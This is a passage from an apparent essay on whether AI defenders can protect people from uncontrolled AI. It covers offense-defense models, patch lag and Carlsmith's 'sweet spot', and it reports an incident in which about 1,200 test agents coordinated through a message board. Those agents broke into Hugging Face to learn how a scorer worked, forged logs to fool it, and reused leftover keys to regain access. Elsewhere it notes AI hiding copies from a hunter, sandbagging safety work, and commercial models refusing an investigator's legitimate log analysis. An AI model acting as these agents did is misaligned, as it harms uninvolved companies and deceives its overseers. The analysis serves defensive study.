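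| Biology | Strongly with attackers | Designing new pathogens quickly | Early detection, and vaccines that spread from person to person | Whether detection keeps up, and whether people accept such vaccines |
| Cyber | Moderately with attackers | Finding flaws, breaking in and self-copying | Proving software correct and repairing it automatically | How fast flaws appear and how fast people adopt the defences |
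| Persuading the public | Unclear, perhaps with attackers | Mass propaganda | Checking claims and exposing manipulation | Whether the truth tends to win |
| Persuading one person | Unclear, depends on the context | Arguments tailored to that person's weaknesses | A personal AI adviser | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical force | Depends on the context | Better drones and new weapons | Surveillance, lasers and stronger infrastructure | Speed of detection and of buying equipment |
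| Economic position | Uncertain | Making or stealing money | Getting to profitable niches first | How much money a takeover needs |

Persuasion could undo a strong defence in another domain. An AI that can't break into a power station's computers might convince an engineer to let it in. A personal AI adviser could warn the engineer, but the engineer would have to trust the adviser more than the other AI, which may be very good at sounding trustworthy.

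In the economic defence, honest AI systems would take most of the profitable work, leaving little income for an uncontrolled one. Barten and Martin point out that honest systems can't compete for stolen money. An attacker also might not need much money, so a dominant share of the legal economy could protect people less than it seems to.

Physical force depends on geography and on the equipment people have already bought, so a defender can't make up for a missing air-defence system by thinking faster. Similarly, a defending AI might design an excellent vaccine in an afternoon and still need months to test, manufacture and deliver it.

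"Sufficient for takeover" is also too strict a test for attacks when the defender's job is to protect people, because a pathogen might kill hundreds of millions without putting any AI in charge. Anyone who uses the theorem to judge a defender should probably replace "takeover" with "irreversible catastrophe", so that more of the single-domain attacks count.

### When both sides invest more

Barak wanted defenders to be as far ahead of attackers as the United States is ahead of North Korea. This standard is a ratio, and the same ratio can be dangerous at one level of effort and safe at another. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, criticise definitions that assume a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, it doesn't follow that $6 million is just enough to beat a defender who spends $2 million.

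For example, a wall along half a border does little good, because an attacker can go round it. A defender who spends twice as much can complete the wall, so the second half is worth far more than the first. France didn't extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it successfully invaded in the Second World War.

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software flaws that its makers don't know about. Suppose a system has ten of these flaws. The attacker finds A of them, the defender finds and repairs D, and the two sides' discoveries are independent. The attacker can then expect to have this many usable flaws:

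A × (10 − D) / 10

If each side finds two flaws, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable ones. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. It falls to 1.6 when each finds eight, and to zero when each finds all ten. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's software example follows this pattern, with attackers gaining at low levels of effort and defenders at high ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

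In the model, the last few repairs are the most valuable because they add the most to the attacker's work. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker must find two flaws if the defender has repaired five of the ten, five flaws if the defender has repaired eight, and all ten if the defender has repaired nine.

Their model of a ground invasion behaves similarly. An army can attack at any of ten places, each place holds a limited number of soldiers, and attackers need twice the defenders' numbers to break through. One unit of force is the most soldiers that fit in one place. If each side has two units, the attackers concentrate their forces and get 1.2 units through. If each side has five, the defenders are dense enough everywhere that nobody gets through. At Normandy in 1944, the Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so the German army had to spread out. With much larger armies on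 both sides, Germany could have defended all the likely beaches more easily.

Better AI tools amount to more effort on both sides, so they could make software less safe for a while and then much safer. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect was ambiguous, but that defenders would have a decisive advantage if their tools found a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared. Defenders could easily fail to meet this condition. If they repair 90 flaws a month while programmers introduce 100, the number of unrepaired flaws keeps growing, however powerful the defender is. AI can find flaws, but it also helps people write a lot more code, some of it flawed.

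Having the same tools as the attackers helps the defender in one case. If both sides search a program with similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the defender can repair the ones the attacker would have used. Flaws that the defender misses do less harm, because the attacker will tend to miss them too. But the defender can't rely on this, since somebody may attack with a different model.

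The model is simple, but its authors checked in an appendix that more realistic assumptions don't remove the basic pattern. They thought the pattern might hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. The literature is divided on cyber conflict in general. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For a particular proposal, it would be more useful to know what share of the flaws in the protected systems the defending AI can find, and how quickly it can repair them.

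### Slow repairs and fast viruses

Finding a flaw doesn't help defenders if nobody can repair it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI often favours attackers, especially in biology and critical infrastructure. Power grids and water systems may run for years or decades with known flaws, a problem called *patch lag*. Operators may be unable to stop the machines to update them, the software's developer may have gone out of business, or an update may be incompatible with other old equipment.

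In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a defender could find all ten flaws in a water system and still have a D of only three if only three get patched. Making the defender smarter wouldn't raise that number. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast such systems with the Chrome browser, which can be more resilient because it gets frequent updates. So AI might make browsers safer while making power grids more dangerous.

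They also give an example of damage that takes a long time to undo. Hackers could make large numbers of digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, and the power surges could burn out transformers that take years to replace. A defender might detect the attack within an hour, but a city could still be left without reliable electricity. Spare transformers would help even if the defender failed completely.

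The argument about infrastructure relies on the point that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, while the defenders must repair every one. This is true of getting into a system but not necessarily of causing a catastrophe. An attacker who gets into one water plant has access only to that plant, and good engineers can design it so that a false sensor reading doesn't poison anyone. The argument is much stronger when many plants use the same software, because one flaw then gives an attacker access to all of them.

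The case is stronger in biology, because cures take a long time to develop and a pathogen keeps spreading in the meantime. Suppose an outbreak doubles every four days and a vaccine takes 60 days. Infections would grow about 33,000-fold before the first dose. Detecting the outbreak 12 days earlier would reduce that number by a factor of eight, while designing the vaccine in one hour instead of one day would make almost no difference. Faster sampling, manufacturing and delivery would therefore help the defence more than extra intelligence would.

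Hendrycks and colleagues mention Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members had limited expertise, and AI could give a similar group much better instructions. But the cult had money and a place to work, and a group needs more than instructions to grow or release a pathogen.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. Bengio and colleagues found that AI can help more with weapons development than the internet alone, but they say larger studies are needed to confirm this. They also say it is unclear whether current tests overestimate or underestimate the danger. Experts disagree about whether AI mainly helps people who already have the skills or lets beginners do something new. Enabling beginners would increase the number of attempts far more than helping skilled people.

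Several protections would work against both kinds of attacker. Buterin recommends cleaner air and early detection, and Bengio and colleagues also list screening DNA orders and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. They think such measures can probably reduce biological risks at least partly, whether or not AI is involved. They also warn that many safeguards inside AI models haven't been thoroughly tested.

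These findings are compatible with an attackers' advantage but don't establish its size. They do support Hendrycks and colleagues' main conclusion, which is to restrict access to AI that can design catastrophic weapons while spreading technology that mainly helps defenders. In the arithmetic above, restricting access reduces N. The United States tried the alternative of stronger defence during the Cold War with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. It spent heavily but never built a shield that could stop them all.

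### How long a lead lasts

Most proposals for a defender assume it will have better AI than its opponents. Even if it starts ahead, other developers may catch up, spies may steal its model, or somebody may publish an equally capable one.

Suppose the defender is four times as capable as the best uncontrolled AI, measured by the length of the tasks each can complete, and both double that length every four months. The uncontrolled AI is then eight months behind. If both slow to one doubling a year, it is two years behind. But if only the defender stops improving and the uncontrolled AI keeps doubling every four months, the lead is gone in eight months. A pause that applies only to responsible developers could therefore hurt the defence, while a pause that applies to everyone would give it more time.

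How the defender uses those months matters more than how many there are. Suppose the best closed model can find a new kind of software flaw, and open models can do the same eight months later. A browser company that repairs its software in two weeks has plenty of time. But if a water company needs five years, anyone with an open model may be able to break in during the last four years and four months. Protecting both companies would require a longer lead or another way to protect the water company, such as disconnecting its pumps from the internet.

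A lead may also stop mattering because performance on some tasks has an upper limit. No superintelligence can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, since perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Such a limit can favour the defender. If a program has ten flaws and the defender has repaired them all, the program stays protected even if an attacker's AI later becomes just as good at finding flaws.

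In biology, a limit on how much extra ability helps could favour attackers. Once an uncontrolled AI can design a pathogen deadly enough to destroy a country, a defender gains nothing from being able to design a deadlier one. The defender has to put its extra ability into detection and treatment, which may have limits of their own, such as how fast a factory can produce vaccine.

Nobody knows how high most of these ceilings are. Commenting on Barten and Martin's post, Seth Herd said the defences they describe could work against human-level AI but not against a superintelligence that could invent and plan far better than people. He thought such defences might provide months to years of extra safety. Barten replied that people who disagree about attack and defence often have different ideas of how capable AI will eventually become. Anyone proposing a defence should therefore say how capable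 an opponent it is designed for. A defender that works against today's agents could be well worth having, but its success wouldn't show that it could handle a superintelligence.

### Would a specialist win?

In a 2016 Facebook post, AI researcher Yann LeCun suggested that the defender might not need to be very capable. He proposed building a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy a malevolent AGI. He expected it to beat an AGI with the same computing power because it could devote all its resources to this one job, while the AGI also had to take over the world. Narrow machines can already outperform people at a single task, as when a $30 toy beats most people at chess.

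LeCun marked the post as "not being really serious", so Muehlhauser (2016) ignored the proposal in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* and answered only LeCun's other claims. But the idea that good AI will beat bad AI comes up often enough to be worth testing.

Specialisation helps when the task stays the same. A chess program is strong because its opponent must play chess, but an AGI that a specialist system is hunting can change the task. It can hide copies of itself, pay people to protect them, or persuade a government to switch the specialist off. To deal with all of this, the specialist would have to understand computers, money, law and people, so it could not be very narrow.

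Another weakness in the argument about resources is that the hunter is now the attacker, so the many-attempts problem works against it. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power and the AGI spends 60 of its units on taking over the world, leaving 40 for hiding against the hunter's 100. If the AGI has made 1,000 copies and the hunter independently finds each with probability 0.999, the hunter finds them all only 37% of the time. If finding a copy takes ten times as much computing power as hiding it, the hunter would need 400 units to overcome the AGI's 40.

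A specialist hunter could plausibly keep an uncontrolled AI small, even if it couldn't destroy every copy. A surviving copy on somebody's old laptop can't do much until it gets more computing power, and the hunter may have far more of it, as Vermeer noted. But the hunter would have to keep containing it for a long time. Barten and Martin add that the law might not allow LeCun's "good AI" to stop the bad one.

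Muehlhauser's reply also matters for the hunter, although he didn't apply it that way. He objected that people who worry about AGI aren't worried about malevolence. An AI can do harm because its goal leaves out something people care about. He quoted Stuart Russell, who explained that a system told to optimise some variables will often push the rest to extreme values. For example, an AI told only to reduce a factory's costs might pollute a river without any hostility towards the people who live nearby.

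A hunter that waited for signs of malevolence might ignore that AI until it had done the damage. Like the gatekeeper, the hunter also has the problem of a single goal. It might shut down a hospital's computers because the AGI could be hiding there, and every rule against such harm gives the AGI somewhere to hide.

### Too weak to help, too strong to control

So far, a stronger defender has always been better. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests an upper limit in *AI for AI safety* (2025), in which he considers how people could use advanced AI to make AI safer. He describes a *sweet spot* with two conditions:

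- The AI is capable enough to radically improve people's ability to develop AI safely, judge its risks and hold back dangerous development, provided people can get it to do this work.
- The AI has no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the measures people have taken to prevent it.

People can use an AI in the sweet spot even if they suspect that it has bad goals, because it lacks the means to act on them. Carlsmith calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone". AI systems there could disempower people, and people's safety depends on the systems choosing not to. He thinks the danger is greater when an AI could succeed in many different ways, or when only a few copies would have to cooperate.

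Carlsmith's idea applies well to defenders, though it isn't specifically about them. A defender has to be strong enough to stop uncontrolled systems and weak enough for everyone else to stop it. Whether any level of strength meets both conditions depends on the opponents. Today's uncontrolled agents are far too weak to take over the world, so a defender could be much stronger than they are and still be in the sweet spot. If an uncontrolled superintelligence appeared, a single defender that could beat it would almost certainly be in the spicy zone.

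Carlsmith isn't sure that there is a sweet spot. AI might become able to disempower people before it becomes capable enough to help much. People might also pass through the sweet spot too quickly. If it covers a fourfold increase in AI's abilities, it would last only eight months with abilities doubling every four months, or two years if development slows to one doubling a year. Carlsmith thinks the sweet spot may be a good time to slow down, because the AI available then could do a lot of useful work in the extra time. But he acknowledges that people have reason to doubt a developer that races towards the danger and promises to slow down at the last moment.

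People might also fail to get good safety work out of an AI that is capable of it. They may be unable to tell good work from bad, and a power-seeking AI might deliberately do the work badly. A defender could, for instance, look very effective by repairing most of the flaws in a network while leaving a few that it could use later.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay said that measuring ability on a single scale is an oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a simple model. The simplification matters here because a defender that was superhuman at repairing software but unable to persuade anyone would be much safer than an AI with the same average ability that was good at both. The commenter also pointed out that different developers have different limits, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. One company can keep its own defender in the sweet spot while another builds something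 the defender can't stop.

People can widen the sweet spot by improving their protections, and AI can help. Carlsmith mentions secure software, better disease surveillance and monitoring for uncontrolled AI. Such protections make attacks harder, so the defender doesn't need to be as strong. They may also make it safe for the defender to be stronger, because they protect people from it too. A city that can run its water and electricity without the defender needs less help from it and can more easily switch it off. Like Buterin's air filters and virus detectors, these protections need makers or inspectors who are independent of the AI.

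## What tests and incidents show about AI defence

Nobody has tested an AI defender against an uncontrolled system that was clearly more capable and determined to beat it. The evidence comes from hacking contests between equals, a competition to find and repair software flaws, and the break-in at Hugging Face. Nearly all of it is about computer security, so it can't show how a defender would cope with a pathogen or with an AI that has won over a government. It does show several problems that have little to do with how clever the defender is.

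### The same AI on both sides

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 matches in which AI agents attacked and defended computers at the same time. The matches took place on Hack The Box, a website where people can practise hacking legally. In each match, two teams got copies of the same vulnerable machine. Each team had 15 minutes, with one agent trying to repair the team's own machine and another trying to break into the opponent's. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so neither side had the better AI.

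The 23 matches produced 46 results, one for each team:

| What counts as success | Teams that managed it (of 46) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Finding a flaw in one's own machine | 28 | 60.9% |
| Repairing at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Repairing a flaw and keeping every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Doing both and keeping the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

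When defenders only have to repair one flaw, they succeed nearly twice as often as attackers. A gap that large would appear only about 2% of the time if the two tasks were equally hard. But defenders lose this lead when they must also keep the machine's services running. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, which knocked out services. In one match, both defenders repaired a flaw and neither attacker got in, yet the teams earned only 0 and 50 of a possible 200 points for keeping their services up.

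A defender like this could cause the harm the attacker intended. If criminals want to stop a hospital from treating patients, they succeed whether the attack or the defence shuts down its computers.

The 54% and the 28% are also hard to compare. A machine can have several flaws, so a team could repair one and still let attackers in through another. The defenders also started with full control of their own machine, while the attackers had only the other machine's address. Even the 15% overstates the defenders' success, because it includes matches in which the attackers never found a way in for the defenders to block.

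Balassone and colleagues describe the stricter results as near-parity between attack and defence, but 46 results are too few to establish this. When defenders must keep services running, the data are consistent with anything from a 14-point lead for defence to a 22-point lead for attack. The true uncertainty is probably larger. Balassone and colleagues treat the 46 results as independent, but in 16 of the 23 matches either both teams repaired something or neither did, so the results depended a lot on which machine the teams drew.

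Some of the conditions limited the attackers. They had trouble with a basic hacking tool, people had to step in to redirect them, and they had only 15 minutes, which is short for an attack with several steps. Only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. With more time, the attackers might have done much better. The two lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software they tested, and the paper urges defenders to adopt software of this kind.

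In the contests, the same model looks like a good defender or a poor one depending on which of the table's definitions of success a reader uses. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* likewise found no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence. Companies selling an AI defender may prefer to quote the 54%, but the last two rows matter more to the people who depend on the machine.

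### Finding flaws without an opponent

AI does better at defence when it has more time and nobody is attacking. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the two-year AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists found 54 of them (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%.

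These are the combined results of all seven teams, so anyone using only one of the systems should expect fewer repairs. The organisers also know the total number of flaws only for those they planted. The teams found 18 real flaws as well, including one that the software's maintainers discovered and repaired at about the same time, but there is no way to know how many real flaws they missed.

If an attacker independently found four of the 63 planted flaws, and all were equally easy to find, the chance that at least one was among the 20 nobody repaired would be about 79%. In practice it would probably be lower, because defenders tend to repair the easy flaws, which attackers also find first. Still, this is the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model where more effort by defenders helps most, and a 68% repair rate is well short of the point where attackers run out of flaws.

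The real flaws were harder to repair than to find, and the teams submitted patches for only 11 of the 18. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 were for software written in Java. The teams patched none of the six real flaws they found in programs written in C, an older language that operating systems still rely on heavily. Three of the 11 patches came without a working demonstration of the flaw, which leaves more checking for the maintainers.

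The most quoted figure from the final is a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's slides define this as the cost of each success, which could be a repair, a demonstration that a flaw exists, an assessment of somebody else's bug report, or a bundle of these. The cost per repaired flaw was much higher, at roughly $6,600. The teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, and repaired 54 different flaws (43 planted and 11 real). A single team would spend less per flaw, since the seven teams often worked on the same ones.

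Even $6,600 is cheap for finding a serious flaw, since companies sometimes pay outsiders hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting one. If cost were the main obstacle, governments could have AI search all important open-source software for less than they spend on one fighter jet.

The finalists have kept finding flaws since then. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for teams that used their systems on critically important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 flaws by the time the programme ended in March 2026. DARPA also tracked how the teams dealt with the people who maintain the software, which matters because a patch has no effect until somebody accepts it. *SoK (2026)*, a research review of the competition, credits the teams with technical advances but also describes unresolved limitations.

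### Why repairs arrive late

The systems in the final took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the competition, said healthcare organisations take an average of 491 days to patch a flaw. Other sectors take 60 to 90 days.

Most of that time goes on steps that the competition didn't test. Somebody has to tell the software's maintainers about the flaw, and they must check the report, agree on a repair and release a new version. Then every organisation that uses the software has to learn about the new version, test it and install it. The patch lag that Hendrycks and colleagues describe occurs at this last stage.

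If writing the patch took 30 days of the total and AI cut this to 45 minutes, the delay would halve in a sector that needs 60 days but fall by only 6% in healthcare, from 491 days to about 461. The slowest organisations gain the least, proportionally, from a faster defender, and hospitals are among the places where an attack can do the most harm.

Releasing a patch can also help attackers. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program to see what changed, which points to the flaw. Until a hospital installs the update, it may be in more danger than before the release, especially if attackers can use AI to compare the versions.

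Letting the defender install its own patches immediately is risky. In the hacking contests, 14 of the 25 teams that repaired a flaw failed to keep every service running. Testing patches before installation is slow, but it catches mistakes of this kind. Before a defender could skip the testing, someone would have to prove that it makes far fewer of them.

Hospitals could patch flaws sooner by paying for spare machines to test updates on, or by buying equipment that they can patch without taking it out of service. Until hospitals patch faster, a system that finds flaws more quickly mostly produces a longer list of unpatched flaws, which would help an attacker who stole it.

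### How 1,200 agents attacked a company

The break-in at Hugging Face was a real attack, although nobody had ordered it. OpenAI was running the ExploitGym test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them separate from one another. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

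Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up a message board that the other agents could find. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked as an organisation. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent hundreds of assignments to others, around a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often delegated parts of the work in turn. Agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, though this sometimes failed and they came into conflict. Some agents recruited others that were nearly out of time, pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but produce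 information for the group.

The group was trying to get a passing score on tasks that it could not pass honestly. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

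About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. The report calls this the first known case of a collective of AI agents attacking somebody without authorisation.

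The agents did little damage compared with the access they had. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected to the tests, according to a Hugging Face summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says they also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. The agents could have changed Hugging Face's source code, but the company's review found no unauthorised changes, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

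Hugging Face thought the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence of the motive, because they could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. On either account, the agents weren't trying to hurt Hugging Face, take over its business or survive. An AI that wanted to do lasting damage could have done a great deal of it with the same access. A defender that looked for malevolence, like the one LeCun imagined, would have found very little.

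### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The main events ran as follows:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people and their tools responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | Searched OpenAI's research network for openings | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
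| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared service in which they had gained administrator access | After another alert, OpenAI took the service offline, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet and began probing Hugging Face | OpenAI did not connect the activity to an attack |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face's tools raised signals, and its security team cut network access on 13 July |
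| 16 July | Still had access to parts of OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own infrastructure | A monitoring alert led OpenAI to discover the link and block the test |

The monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The people who read it traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using an improvised message board, but they didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't realise what the message board meant. OpenAI took another 23 days to connect its own agents with an attack on another company. The alert that started the investigation came from separate activity inside OpenAI, so OpenAI might have made the discovery even later if the agents had left its own systems alone that weekend.

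Hugging Face was faster but also had trouble recognising the attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company credits AI with discovering the break-in. Its security software uses a language model to sort through alerts, and links between several of them revealed the intrusion. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several tools produced signals during the attack, but the system didn't rank them as urgent enough and nobody put them together in time. The two accounts are compatible if the AI found the pattern late. The agents had about two and a half days between the first data leak and Hugging Face cutting off their access.

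Most of that time fell on a weekend, and 44% of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face could reconstruct took place on Saturday 11 July. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

A faster human response would have helped, but the attack also lost momentum by itself. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified. They don't know why. The remaining agents weren't finding much about the scorer, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. AI helped to notice the agents and, later, to work out what they had done, but people cut the connection, and many of the agents had already stopped by then. The incident is therefore not an example of AI defence beating an AI attack.

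Old mistakes also helped the attackers. According to noze, one stolen credential opened several groups of machines because somebody had accidentally given it far too many permissions. Limiting what each program can do, as Peterson, Miller and Duettmann recommend, would have slowed the agents down without requiring a second AI.

### Whether a defender would have stopped it

An AI defender with the authority to halt tests could have ended the episode on 27 June. It wouldn't have needed to be stronger than the agents, because OpenAI owned the machines and could switch them off. A false alarm would have done little harm, because even if the defender had stopped the whole test, researchers could have started it again.

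Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board. In a test, the defender can stop all of them as a precaution. If the agents worked for hospitals and banks, the defender would have to pick out the 1,200 or shut down a lot of useful work along with them.

OpenAI says the guardrails in its released products, which it had left out of the test, would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That may well be true, but OpenAI is assessing its own product, and nobody has tested those guardrails against 1,200 cooperating agents. The more practical lesson is that a developer needs its defences most when it tests the strongest models, which is also when it has a reason to switch some defences off.

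A defender that struck back would have been dangerous. The agents ran much of the attack from a computing account they had hijacked from an uninvolved customer of another company. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that account while fighting the intrusion. If it had instead sent a program to wipe the account, it would have destroyed the customer's work and the best evidence of what had happened. OpenAI's agents could still have carried on, because they were running on OpenAI's machines.

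For a week after the attack, Hugging Face also didn't know who was responsible. According to Schneier on Security, the attack would have caused an international crisis if the agents had been a Chinese company's model. The players in RAND's exercises faced the same uncertainty in a scenario where 26 people had died. A defender that blamed the wrong country within seconds could turn an accident into a conflict. Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out who was responsible by comparing their evidence. OpenAI found credentials that Hugging Face had already reported stolen, and both companies had seen the same outside account in their logs.

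Removing the agents took longer than finding them. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. By 23 July, the company believed it had shut down all the work involving that family of research models, but it found another copy still running and stopped it on 29 July. All of this happened on OpenAI's own computers, where the company had the logs and could shut the agents down, and where the agents were not trying very hard to hide.

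What the agents left behind was also dangerous. On 19 July, agents that were based on a different research model and hadn't taken part in the original attack found access keys that the earlier ones had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. If a hunter had deleted all 1,200 original agents but left their tools behind, those tools could have made an attack much easier for the next group.

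### Investigating with AI

AI was most useful to Hugging Face after the attack. The company had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline and list the credentials that the attackers had touched. It says this took hours instead of the days people would normally need. The attackers had disguised much of their traffic, so an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had handled. Hugging Face found the rest once the analysis had recovered the key to the disguise.

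Hugging Face first tried commercial models (Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze), which blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face recommends that other organisations choose and test such a model before they need it.

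CFG warns that nobody can contain an open-weight model after release, but this also means that nobody can withhold it from the victim of an attack. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, two programmes that began in 2026, try to avoid this trade-off by giving defenders early or wider access to the strongest models. Such access might have spared Hugging Face the refusals. But the company also wanted to keep stolen passwords and attack data from leaving its own systems, which it couldn't do with a model that runs on another company's computers.

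GLM-5.2 may well have been weaker than the models behind the attack, so in one sense a weaker AI did help defend people against a stronger one. But it did so by reading records without time pressure, when the attacker could no longer respond. That work requires patience more than exceptional ability, and it is very different from fighting a stronger opponent that can change its plans.

The records themselves may be unreliable. The agents at OpenAI built tools to fool the scorer by making their logs show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they saw were small tests, but they couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries. A defender that watches other AI systems through their logs needs a copy stored where those systems can't reach it.

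The investigators also depended on AI because there was so much material. They used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, which OpenAI provided free, and they describe the AI agents that did much of the reading as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important except where they note it. Their account of the incident is the best independent one, but its scope did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

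*How good are slop-vestigators?* tests AI systems on a similar job. In its benchmark, the systems try to reproduce an investigation into a swarm of OpenAI agents that colluded through a message board. The best models covered up to 51% of the findings, and they did better with more time. That is useful as a first pass, but an investigation can easily go wrong if the missing findings include who was responsible.

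In the benchmark, OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the swarm came from inside an AI company, even when the testers altered the data to point to Anthropic. This bias could have a harmless cause in their training. Whatever the cause, a company that uses its own model to investigate its own agents should probably have a competitor's model examine the same evidence.

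## Does a defender weaken the safety of having many systems?

A competitor's model is useful as a second investigator only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Similarly, if many AI systems each miss different dangers, together they protect people well, and a defender that disrupts them does real harm. The harm is smaller if they all miss the same dangers, because people then have less protection than they think.

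### What five checkers provide

Suppose five AI systems watch a sixth, and each misses 10% of the dangerous things it does. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same danger one time in 100,000. But suppose 20% of each system's misses have a cause that affects all five, such as a gap in the data they all learned from. 20% of 10% is 2%, so all five miss 2% of dangers together. Each one also misses about 8% for reasons of its own, but those misses almost never coincide in all five, so the total stays at about 2%, which is 2,000 times the figure for independent misses.

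Engineers use *common-cause models* like this one to judge how much safety backup equipment adds. The model also shows what happens as the number of checkers grows:

| Number of checkers | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.0% |

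When some misses have a shared cause, the second checker helps a lot, the third helps a little, and the rest add almost nothing. Cutting the proportion of misses with a shared cause from a fifth to a tenth would halve the risk to 1%, which adding more checkers could not do.

The 2% applies to dangers that turn up at random. An uncontrolled system with information about the shared gap would use it every time, and all five checkers would miss the danger.

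It may also take more than one system to stop the sixth. If at least three of the five must notice the danger, they fail 0.9% of the time when their misses are independent and about 2.5% of the time with the shared cause. The shared cause makes less difference here only because the failure rate with independent misses is already much higher than one in 100,000.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

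Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer would run every version and follow the majority. In the 1980s, the flap controls of the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs, and so did some Swedish railway signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. The method works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

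Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

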